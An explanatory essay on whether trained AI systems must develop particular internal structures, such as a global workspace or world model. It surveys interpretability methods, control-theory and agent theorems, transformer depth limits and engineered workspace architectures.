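# Unplanned internal mechanisms in trained AI systems, and whether advanced intelligence requires particular internal structures

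## How training produces mechanisms nobody designed, and what "required" can mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that nobody chose by hand. Engineers decide how the numbers combine, state a goal, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers until the program meets the goal. The finished network often works very well, but its builders often cannot explain how. Interpretability researchers study the computation inside these networks and find mechanisms, which are parts of the computation that do an identifiable job, such as keeping track of a chess board, although no engineer put them there.

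*A global workspace in language models*, published by the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, describes a small set of internal patterns, the J-space, that emerged in its Claude models during training and resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists ascribe to the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the two neuroscientists who open the collection suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing, one on which brains and machines converge. If they are right, anyone could infer something about the inside of a future AI system from its abilities alone. That claim is much broader than the discovery and needs a different kind of evidence.

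### Why the goal does not fix the method

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. Training starts from random values. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the desired one. The training program uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for each parameter, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new value = old value − step size × slope. This process, repeated over many examples, is called gradient descent.

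The loss depends only on a network's outputs. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much freedom this leaves for the network's internals, using about the simplest network with a hidden layer. It multiplies an input x by a table of weights W₁ to get a hidden representation, then multiplies that by a second table W₂, so the output is ŷ = W₂W₁x. The loss is the squared error over P training examples, (1/2P) Σ‖ŷₙ − yₙ‖², and it depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁. Suppose each table holds a single number and the task is to multiply by six. The weights could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −0.5 and −12, and each pair gives a different hidden value. Larger tables allow much more freedom, because replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible table Q, leaves every output unchanged. To illustrate this, Braun and colleagues took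 a task in which a network places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that solve it perfectly while the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

Networks that produce identical outputs can have very different internal structures, and the difference matters when someone changes the network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that output the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search with no fixed target, and the other came from gradient descent aimed at the finished picture. Both take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so the activity of each internal unit can also be drawn as a picture. The evolved network came close to using one component for each regularity in the image. The trained network had split single concepts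 into disconnected pieces and tangled them with unrelated ones, which Kumar and colleagues liken to spaghetti code. When they varied individual weights, the evolved network gave far more sensible variations on the skull. This is a toy domain with one image per network, and it cannot settle whether large language models are tangled in the same way.

More thorough testing of behaviour would not help. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an exact example with two tiny systems. In one, each of four units reads the other three. In the other, the units form a chain and each copies the one before it, with some noise. Two time steps after an input, the output matches it with probability 0.5776 in both systems, whatever state they started in, so no experiment on that input and output could tell them apart. But a measure of how far the parts work as an integrated whole is 0.28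 bits for the first system and zero for the second.

### Inside a transformer

The mechanisms a network develops therefore depend on more than its goal, and one influence is its wiring. Most current language models use a wiring scheme called the transformer, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position, the model keeps a running list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, describes the stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

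A layer is one stage of processing, and it has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between positions: a head compares the current position with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and brings back a weighted mixture of what it finds there. Feed-forward blocks, usually called MLPs (short for multilayer perceptrons), work on each position separately and transform what is already in the stream. Both kinds add their results to it:

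new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

At the first layer, the stream encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed table converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Engineers train a base model by lowering a single quantity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Further training turns the base model into an assistant. In both stages, nobody specifies what the intermediate layers should write into the stream.

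Researchers usually treat a representation as a direction in the space of possible stream vectors. The further a vector extends in the "France" direction, the more strongly the model represents France at that point. Because all components add to the same stream, every transformer has a shared channel before training begins. So anyone who reports that training has produced a workspace must mean something more specific than a shared channel.

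### Probing, ablation and replacement

In probing, the most modest way to study a model's internal activity, researchers record that activity on many inputs and fit a simple classifier to predict some fact from it. Dehaene and Naccache mention a language model trained only on written chess moves, in which probing uncovered an encoding of the whole 8×8 board and an estimate of the opponent's rating. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Anthropic compares such unused information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

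Ablation removes part of a network's activity, or sets it to zero, to find out what stops working. If a chess model without the pattern that represents the board still wrote well-formed notation but began to make illegal moves, that would suggest the model uses the pattern to choose its moves. Ablation can overstate or understate a pattern's importance. Deleting anything large may push a network into states that never occurred in training, and the general damage can be mistaken for the loss of a specific function, so careful studies also delete unrelated patterns of the same size. Other components may also take over the missing function and hide the loss.

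Evidence from replacement is harder to explain away. The researcher swaps one internal representation for another and predicts the specific output that should follow. For example, a researcher might replace a bishop with a knight on a chess model's internal board, then check whether the model moves a knight. A network that was merely damaged would seldom produce the predicted output. But replacement, too, tests only the network being studied, and a different network might play equally good chess without such a board.

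### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars published global workspace theory in 1988. Baars, Geld and Kozma restate the puzzle behind it in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (2021): conscious thought is serial and very limited, while the nervous system behind it is mostly unconscious, works in parallel and has enormous capacity. Baars found the answer in AI. Research groups under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had designed systems in which many specialised programs solved problems together through a short-lived common memory. In Baars's theory, the mind is organised in a similar way, and whatever enters the common memory is broadcast to all the specialists. Baars and colleagues compare this broadcast to a fire alarm, which has to reach everyone because nobody knows beforehand exactly who will need to respond. The 1988 theory was purely psychological and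 made no claims about the cortex.

*The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access* (Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache, 2011) sets out a later version of workspace theory that specifies the anatomy. Specialised processors occupy distinct areas of the cortex and have mainly local or medium-range connections. The workspace consists of neurons with long axons, especially dense in prefrontal and other associative regions, that exchange signals with distant areas. For roughly the first 300 milliseconds, a stimulus passes up through the processors without awareness. If it fits current goals, feedback amplifies it until activity jumps to a self-sustaining, brain-wide state called ignition. Inhibition meanwhile shuts out competitors, so the workspace holds one content at a time. In simulations of the model, an identical brief pulse ignited the network on one trial and died away on another,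 depending on the background activity at the time.

A machine has no axons, so a test for machines must state the theory in terms of information flow. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) picks out two processes, uptake, which determines what enters the workspace, and broadcast, which sends it to the modules. In their own contribution to the 2026 commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long characterise the theory by four conditions:

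- Modules: the system has specialised subsystems that do sophisticated work in parallel.
- Bottleneck: these subsystems connect to a workspace of limited capacity, so that something must select what gets in.
- Global broadcast: whatever is in the workspace goes to all the modules.
- Selection: what enters next depends on what the workspace holds now, which lets it direct the modules through a complex task.

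A system can meet some of these four conditions and fail others. If a camera module and a microphone module feed a narrow channel that drives a speech module, the system has a bottleneck but no global broadcast, since nothing flows back to the camera module. The theory is about consciousness, but one can check all four without deciding whether the system experiences anything.

Global neuronal workspace theory is disputed even for brains. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested it against integrated information theory, using criteria that proponents of both had agreed on in advance. According to the review *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, recordings from 256 people undermined the central prediction of each theory. Workspace theory had predicted a prefrontal ignition when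 a stimulus disappears, but none occurred, although the same sites had responded strongly when the stimulus appeared. The theory's proponents have published their own interpretation of the data. This dispute complicates the question of convergence, because the brain is not yet a confirmed example of a workspace, and a machine that matches the theory therefore matches only a hypothesis about the brain.

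### From "present" to "required"

It is easy to move from a modest claim about an unplanned structure to a stronger one without noticing. The table lists these claims in order of strength.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Present | This trained network contains the structure | Probing, or another way of reading internal activity |
| Used | This network's behaviour depends on the structure | Ablation or replacement |
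| Convergent | Systems trained independently of one another reliably form it | Comparison across training runs, designs and developers |
| Required under constraints | No system with stated resources, architecture and training can reach a stated ability without it | A proof, or determined attempts to do without it that keep failing |
| Required outright | No system of any kind can have the ability without it | A proof that covers every possible design |

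Wings and flight illustrate the differences. Dissecting a sparrow shows that it has wings, but not that it uses them to fly, since an ostrich also has wings and cannot fly. To find out whether the sparrow uses its wings to fly, one has to bind them and see whether it still can. Even doing this to every sparrow would not show whether other animals need wings to fly. The evidence for convergence comes from insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whose wings evolved separately.

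The four independent origins of winged flight are impressive, but they do not prove that flight requires wings. Evolution can only modify existing bodies, and all four lineages might have missed the same alternative. Proving necessity takes an argument about what cannot work. An animal that is heavier than air and powered by muscle can stay up only by pushing air downwards, and because it has so little power to spare, it needs a broad surface to push with. This argument holds only under those conditions. A hot-air balloon flies without wings because it is lighter than the air it displaces, so flight in general does not require them.

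Braun and colleagues proved a similar result for two-layer linear networks, and simulations supported the principle in nonlinear ones. A network can achieve low error, cope with noisy inputs or generalise well to new ones without the similarities among its hidden representations following the structure of the task. But if its output must withstand random disturbances to its weights, those similarities must follow that structure. Whether a structure is required can therefore depend on whether the network must tolerate noise in its inputs or in its weights.

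Workspaces may depend on constraints in the same way. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) points out that a high-capacity AI system might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems at once, and so need no special workspace. The paper is about consciousness, but the point applies equally to abilities. A brain of fixed size could need a bottleneck that a machine with spare capacity can do without.

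The structure in any such discovery may instead be a by-product of the data, the architecture or the measuring method, and not needed for the ability. Nearly all vertebrates have red blood because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, is red, but the colour plays no part in carrying it. Nobody could remove the red from a bird's blood without changing the haemoglobin, so a crude ablation would make redness look vital. In a transformer, the shared residual stream might produce workspace-like traits whatever the task, and a method that searches for patterns with a strong influence on the output will find them in almost any network. Even a structure that a network uses, and that other networks also form, can be a by-product in this sense if some other arrangement would have worked as well, so the by-product explanation conflicts only with claims that the structure is necessary.

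### Which ability?

Flight was a convenient example because people mostly agree on when an animal is flying. There is no similar agreement on what counts as "advanced intelligence." Someone who claims that advanced intelligence requires a particular structure can always dismiss a capable system without that structure as not really intelligent, and then no evidence can count against the claim.

*Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), an early statement of the neuronal theory, puts the requirement in a better form by tying it to specific tasks. It accepts that considerable processing goes on without consciousness, but holds that consciousness is required for tasks that involve keeping information for some time, combining operations in new ways, or generating intentional behaviour spontaneously. A researcher can give a person such a task and see whether they manage it.

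Multi-hop reasoning, in which answering a question depends on an intermediate fact that the question does not state, gives language models a comparable task. To name the capital of the country where the Danube begins, a model first has to work out that the country is Germany. A claim about what this task requires must also specify the model's resources, because a model that writes out a chain of thought, its reasoning in text before the answer, can write "Germany" there and has less need to store it internally. A testable claim of necessity might be that no transformer with a given number of layers, trained only to predict text and writing nothing before its answer, can exceed a given accuracy on two-step questions unless it holds the intermediate fact in a form that many of its later components can read. A single network that exceeded that accuracy without such a form would refute the claim.

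## Proofs that a capable agent must contain certain structures

A proof is the strongest evidence that an ability requires a structure, because it also covers systems that nobody has built yet. Since 1970, control theorists and AI researchers have tried to prove that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its environment. Their theorems infer an agent's internal structure from what it achieves. The meaning of "contain" varies greatly between theorems, and it is easy to think they prove more than they do.

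### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system," a paper whose title states its conclusion. A regulator acts on a system to hold some outcome steady, as a heating controller does with the temperature of a house. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the same outcome occurs every time and grows as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as low as possible.

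The proof of the good regulator theorem covers less than the original paper's title suggests. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem applies only to the simplest of the optimal regulators and assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state. Such a regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, which means that it takes a single action for each state of the system, although several states may share an action. For example, if a controller heats when the weather is cold, rests when it is mild and cools when it is hot, the "model" is the rule that pairs weather with action.

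That rule may carry no information about the weather. If a house is so well insulated that its temperature never changes, the simplest optimal controller does nothing in every state, and this constant rule still counts as a homomorphic image. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) remark that "some imagination is needed" to get from the theorem to its usual reading. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

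Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proved a version that covers every good regulator, including those that sense only part of their surroundings. An outside observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses new information. But this model may again be trivial, and it is part of an interpretation that the observer can choose to adopt, so nobody could find it by examining the regulator's internal parts.

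### The internal model principle

Control theorists reached a firmer conclusion by setting the controller a harder task. Suppose a cold spell would lower a room's temperature by 10 degrees, and the controller supplies 9 degrees of heating for each degree the room is below its target. The room settles 1 degree below target, where 9 degrees of heating offset all but 1 of the 10 degrees of cooling. Supplying more heating per degree shrinks this error but never removes it, because the controller heats only while there is an error.

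An integrator, which adds up the error over time, removes the error completely. It keeps raising the heat until the error reaches zero and then holds that level. To do this, it must produce a constant signal even when the error is zero, which matches the constant disturbance from the cold spell. If the disturbance rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses a home thermostat to explain the general rule, the internal model principle, which says that a controller can regulate exactly against a whole class of signals only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

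Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, traces the best-known version of the internal model principle to Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham, who proved it for linear systems in the mid-1970s. Their theorem requires the regulation to be robust, meaning that it survives small changes in the system itself. Some such condition is necessary because, as Sontag points out, a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly but contains no signal generator. Wonham and Hepburn later extended part of the theory to nonlinear systems, though *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes one of that extension's assumptions as rather difficult to motivate.

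Where the conditions hold, the internal model is a working part of the machinery that an engineer could point to on a circuit diagram. It is a clear case of a structure required under constraints, but a very narrow one, because the principle requires the thermostat to reproduce the disturbance but not to model the room.

### Causal models in robust agents

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, looked for a similar result about agents that make good decisions after their environment changes. They treat each change as an intervention, in which something outside the system forces a variable to a new value or transforms it. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but must judge each patient's risk well without retraining by trial and error. The doctor's regret, δ, is the expected utility lost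 compared with the best possible decisions.

If the agent's regret is zero for every mixture of interventions on individual variables, an observer can reconstruct the environment's causal structure from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction includes every variable that influences the utility, even those the agent never sees. If the regret is a small positive amount δ, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links.

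The method finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a drug helps by 1 unit after intervention A and harms by 3 units after intervention B, and an observer tells the agent that A has happened with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. Giving the drug is worthwhile when q × 1 exceeds (1 − q) × 3, so an optimal agent switches at q = 0.75. An observer who sees the switch at 0.75 learns that the harm is three times the benefit. With enough such mixtures, the switching points determine the whole causal model.

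The theorem has exceptions only in finely tuned environments that would almost never arise by chance, but its assumptions are more restrictive. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, an assumption that fits diagnosis but not driving. The agent must also cope with interventions on every variable, which no doctor can do. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

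### General agents and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that act over many steps and change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state s and chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). These transition probabilities never change, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and it always has at least two available actions. A world model here is a set of bounded-error estimates of the transition probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

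A goal names states or actions that must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Sub-goals can follow one another in a chain, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and "or" can join alternative chains. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. A goal-conditioned agent is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. It is a bounded agent, with failure rate δ and maximum depth n, if for every goal up to that depth

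P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

With δ = 0.5, for example, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. The definition does not depend on how the agent was built or trained.

To see how a researcher can extract a model from such an agent, imagine a sticky door that opens with probability p at each push. The researcher gives the agent a choice of two goals, each of which involves pressing a button and then pushing the door 50 times. If the agent presses the left button, its goal is for the door to open at most k times. If it presses the right button, its goal is for the door to open more than k times. The agent cannot influence how often the door opens, so only its choice of button matters. When k is 0, the right button is almost certainly better. The researcher repeats the offer with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and notes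 when the agent switches to the left button. A perfect agent switches when k reaches the median number of openings, which is close to 50p. If it switches at k = 25, the researcher estimates p as 25/50 = 0.5. By doing the same for every combination of state, action and next state, the researcher can recover the complete world model without looking inside the agent.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only by a limited amount. Richens and colleagues proved that

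|estimate − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Fifty pushes correspond to a goal of depth 101, because each push involves two sub-goals and the button adds one. If p = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the bound at depth 101 is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate must fall between 0.4 and 0.6. At depth 5, which allows only two pushes, the bound is √(0.5/2) = 0.5, so the estimate could be anything from 0 to 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take a depth of 10,001. For any failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, so even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must encode an accurate model if it satisfies the definition. The bound is less informative for rare events. For p = 0.01 at depth 101, the error can be as large as 0.02, so an agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and still satisfy the definition.

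The formula breaks down at depth 1, where n − 1 is zero, and a separate theorem covers agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent can be optimal without encoding any transition probability. To get through the door in one step, it needs only to encode that pushing works better than pulling, and it behaves the same whether the two chances are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can narrow down a transition probability from such an agent's choices, so the requirement for a model comes from the need to chain steps together.

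The definition of a bounded agent is very demanding, since an agent that always fails even one goal does not meet it. Richens and colleagues therefore ran experiments on agents that do not meet it. They trained the agents on records of random wandering in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals. Even so, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result comes from one small environment, and the theorem does not guarantee it for agents that fall outside its exact conditions.

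### Extensions and objections in 2026

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state, as long as δ is below one half. For agents that do not randomise, goals that join just two chains are enough.

The extension also shows how little the agent may need to understand, since it applies even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the best policy for the test goals is to press a button and then move at random until the required pushes have happened. The agent only has to reason about the first move, by calculating which alternative is likelier. The result depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in such an environment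 could be optimal without any knowledge of it. Penalising slow success might also make the theorem false.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no real agent is competent at everything. They prove that any less-than-optimal policy that depends only on the current state will fall below any fixed standard once goals are deep enough. This result is limited because long chains of sub-goals usually require an agent to remember which ones it has completed, and such a policy has no memory. Their more useful alternative is to test one transition at a time, with goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. An agent that passes must have an accurate estimate of its probability, with an error of order 1/n plus a term proportional to δ, but may be completely wrong about everything else. For example, an agent that shops online might have an excellent model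 of logging in and a poor one of pages it seldom needs. The test requires the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model but can't be used to learn about an unknown environment.

### A lookup table also passes

All these proofs recover the model from behaviour. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The conference version of their paper was titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is closer to what they proved than "need". "Contain" can also mislead, especially because researchers use "world model" for many different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among them.

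An agent could consist of nothing but a huge table that lists the right action for every combination of goal and history. It would behave exactly like an agent that plans with a simulator, so the theorem applies to it, and a researcher could extract every transition probability from its choices. But no row holds a transition probability and no part of the table predicts anything, so a researcher using ablation would find no world model to remove.

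The usual reply is that such a table could not exist. In the environment with 20 states and five actions, a full world model has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 numbers. Cifuentes counts at least on the order of 2^10,000 goals of depth 50 that join two chains, a number with more than 3,000 digits. No physical memory could hold a row for each. An agent can also practise only a tiny share of these goals in training, and the table would have no entries for the rest. An agent that succeeds at goals it has never practised must be working out its answers from something more compact.

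This reply is a good one when the range of goals is vast, but the proof needs only about n either-or goals for each transition. With 50 pushes and 2,000 transitions, that is roughly 100,000 goals. A phone could store the right first move for each, along with a small table of routes between states. An agent built this way would meet every condition the proof uses.

Limits on memory and data make a pure lookup table implausible in a capable agent, but they do not determine which of the many compact alternatives training will find. The need for compression therefore does not prove that the agent contains a world model. A large collection of partial rules may also be small enough to store and good enough to pass most tests, and experimenters have found networks that predict well without a coherent world model.

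### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a research programme to address this gap. A selection theorem would start from a process that favours some agents over others, such as evolution or training, and derive what the surviving agents are like across a broad range of environments. He wanted to use such theorems to determine what kind of thing an agent's goals and world model are, and how they connect to each other and to the world. Such a theorem could in principle rule out the lookup table, because a selection process can penalise size and failure on new tasks.

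Wentworth acknowledged the limits of existing arguments. They show that a strategy without a certain form is strictly dominated by some other strategy, which is a reason to expect that other strategy to win, all else equal. They do not analyse the selection process. One of them implies that an agent with internal state may pursue several utility functions at once, but according to Wentworth it reveals very little about world models or internal architecture.

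In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves theorems of this kind that require good performance only on average. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the event has a probability of 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it has to bet the same way. However it bets, its chance of winning across the pair is on average 37.5% below the best possible. An agent that does better must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents that do not know which of several environments they are in. If two environments pass through the same state but require different actions there, a near-optimal agent's memory in that state must differ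 between them.

Unlike the earlier theorems, these constrain the agent's internal state. But in both papers, memory can be any function of the history, including a complete record of it. A transformer can access all the text in its context, so it may satisfy the theorems without compressing anything.

Nayebi also proves that when an agent's tasks fall into separate groups, its memory must preserve the distinctions that matter for each group, which Nayebi calls informational modularity. One undivided memory could preserve them all, so the result does not imply separate modules. Another result is that two near-perfect agents that face the same tasks must have the same memory states up to relabelling, provided neither memory contains distinctions that the tasks do not need. Ordinary training does not enforce that condition. The elephant-shaped representations that Braun and colleagues built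 show how much else a network can represent while solving its task perfectly.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

The theorems so far treat the agent as a rule for choosing actions and put no limit on the machine that carries it out. Complexity theorists who study transformers start with the machine's limits. A transformer with L layers processes every token in L rounds, however hard the problem is, and handles all positions at once in each round. Some problems seem to need more than L sequential steps.

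If a ball is under one of five cups, a person with a long written list of swaps can follow it by taking the swaps one at a time. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Complexity theorists generally assume that TC⁰ is smaller than a neighbouring class called NC¹. If that is true, following the ball lies outside TC⁰, and every such transformer fails once the list of swaps is long enough.

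Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a related limit in 2024 without unproven assumptions. Their task is a chain of L look-ups, each depending on the result of the one before. A transformer with L layers can do it only if its residual stream gets much wider as the input gets longer, but one extra layer makes the task far easier. Multi-hop questions have the same structure, but they usually involve two or three hops and current models have dozens of layers, so these limits do not explain why a model fails at them.

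Writing out intermediate steps lets a model compute more steps in sequence, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers. In the cups example, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each pass handles only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

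A minimum depth still does not determine what the layers represent. With a few more layers, the transformer could combine swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, combine swaps 3 and 4 in the same round, and keep combining the results in pairs, so that 1,000 swaps take about ten rounds. It would give the right answer without representing where the ball was after the seventh swap. A researcher who assumed that any successful network must track the ball would look for a representation that does not exist in this one.

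### No theorem yields a workspace

None of these theorems shows that a capable agent must have a global workspace. Nayebi comes closest, suggesting in a closing discussion that the structures expected in capable agents mirror ideas such as global broadcast, and calling these structures inevitable consequences of competence. But the paper's theorems concern predictions and the distinctions that memory must preserve, and do not involve broadcast, a channel of limited capacity, or competition to enter one.

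A proof that starts from behaviour alone cannot show that an agent must contain a workspace. For any agent that pursues a finite list of goals for a limited time, there is a lookup table that behaves identically and has no modules or shared channel. The premises must therefore include limits on the machine. The results on depth include one, but it restricts the number of rounds of processing, and the conclusion is a minimum number of rounds. A theorem about workspaces would probably have to assume limits on communication. It might assume many specialised processors, too little wiring to connect every pair, and tasks that require unpredictable combinations of processors. It would then have to prove that no arrangement with that amount of wiring can reach a stated accuracy without a shared channel.

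## Why a shared workspace would be useful, and what happens when engineers build one in

Limits on communication are a reason to use a shared workspace, though nobody has proved that they make one necessary. When many specialised parts have to share their results, a common channel is an efficient way to connect them. Engineers have relied on this argument since the 1970s, and more recently they have tested it by comparing neural networks with and without a built-in workspace.

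### Counting the links

Suppose a system has n specialists, each storing information in its own format. A vision module might represent a dog by its outline, and a language module by its name. If every specialist sends results directly to every other, the system needs n(n − 1) translators, one for each ordered pair, because turning outlines into names is a different job from turning names into outlines. With a common format, each specialist needs only one translator to write to it and one to read from it, for a total of 2n.

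Connecting two specialists requires 4 translators with a common format but only 2 with direct translation. For three specialists, both arrangements require 6. For 20, direct translation requires 380 and the common format requires 40. Adding a twenty-first specialist then requires 40 more translators with direct translation but only 2 more with the common format.

*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) shows that language models can communicate through a shared space without a separate translator for each pair. The researchers took three models trained from different random starting values and gave each a pair of adapters, one to translate its internal states into the shared space and one to translate them back. They then added a fourth model and trained a pair of adapters for it. The fourth model could exchange internal states with the first with only a mild loss of performance,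 although no translation between those two had been trained. The models differed only in their random starting values, so their internal formats were probably easier to reconcile than those of a system that handles images and one that handles words.

Translators also need training data, and direct translation among 20 specialists would require matched examples, such as pictures with captions, for each of 190 pairs. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) describe a design by Benjamin Devillers and colleagues that connects a vision network and a language network through a shared workspace. In part of its training, the system translates a representation into the other format and back, then checks whether the result matches the original. This works on pictures without captions and text without pictures, so the system needs fewer matched examples.

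A common format also allows combinations that nobody planned. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driving. A danger signal might come from a module that processes sound or one that processes images, and it might need to interrupt steering or radio tuning. If all these modules use one format for danger, a steering module that has learned to respond to a child in the road can also respond to a strange thud under the wheels. With direct links between modules, it could respond to the thud only if training had already set up that connection.

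### When a workspace is not worth having

The saving depends on three conditions: there are many specialists, each link uses substantial resources, and nobody knows in advance which specialists will need to communicate. If 20 specialists always work in the same order, like stations on an assembly line, they need only 19 direct links, compared with 40 for a common format.

The number of links also doesn't show how long messages take to send. A system with 380 direct links can send 380 messages at once, while a workspace that holds one item has to pass them on one at a time. The workspace needs less wiring but takes longer, so a machine with plenty of wiring and little time may work better with direct links.

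In a transformer, the residual stream already provides most of the connections between components, but training has to settle the format. A model could write "Germany" in one direction for the components that look up capitals and in another for those that look up currencies. Or it could write "Germany" once, in a direction that both can read, and a component that looks up national anthems could use it too. The second arrangement takes up less of the stream, so it would not be surprising if training produced it. This argument supports only a common format. The limited capacity of a global workspace needs a separate justification, because the number of translators is 2n whether the channel holds one item or a million.

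### Why limit the capacity?

Goyal and colleagues argue that the workspace's limited capacity is useful in itself, though in a brain it could simply result from having finite tissue. When little information can get through, the system has to learn which information matters for the task, and its modules are more likely to specialise. Limiting what modules can write to the workspace also keeps its contents coherent, which matters if one module's output implies turning left and another's turning right.

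A workspace can select an item quickly. Huang and Wang summarise the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model of workspace theory by Lenore and Manuel Blum. In this model, processors submit short messages that compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The winner enters a memory that holds one message, and the machine broadcasts it to every processor. With 1,024 processors, such a tournament takes ten rounds.

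### Blackboards and central memories

The best-known early system with a shared workspace was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Its specialist modules worked on different levels of speech, such as syllables, words and phrases, and communicated through a shared data structure called the blackboard. A word module might post a guess that a stretch of sound was "tell me". A phrase module could read that guess and post a prediction of the next word, which other modules would check against the sound. A scheduler chose which module to run next. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, Hearsay-II correctly interpreted roughly 90% of its test sentences.

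Another Carnegie Mellon program, Harpy, did better without a blackboard. Its builders compiled the pronunciations, vocabulary and grammar into a single network of about 15,000 states, and the program searched for the path that best fitted the sound. It understood about 95% of the sentences and needed less computation than Hearsay-II. The test's vocabulary and grammar were small and fixed, so Harpy's builders could work out in advance how the different kinds of knowledge would combine, and Hearsay-II's flexibility was of little use.

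Designers of cognitive architectures, which are programs meant to reproduce the general organisation of human thought, also used central memories. In Soar, if-then rules read from and write to one working memory. In ACT-R, separate modules for vision, memory and movement each place a single item in a small buffer, and one rule at a time responds to the buffers' contents. All these systems show that a central memory can coordinate many skills, but because people wrote their basic machinery by hand, they are no evidence about what a learning system would develop.

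### A workspace between neural modules

Goyal and colleagues brought the idea into modern neural networks in 2021. In an ordinary transformer, attention compares every position with every other. They replaced these pairwise comparisons with a workspace of a few memory slots, which the positions write to and then read from. In the write step, the positions compete, and the slots take in a weighted mixture of the winners' contents. In some versions, only a fixed number of positions, such as five, can write. In the read step, every position retrieves relevant information from the slots and updates itself.

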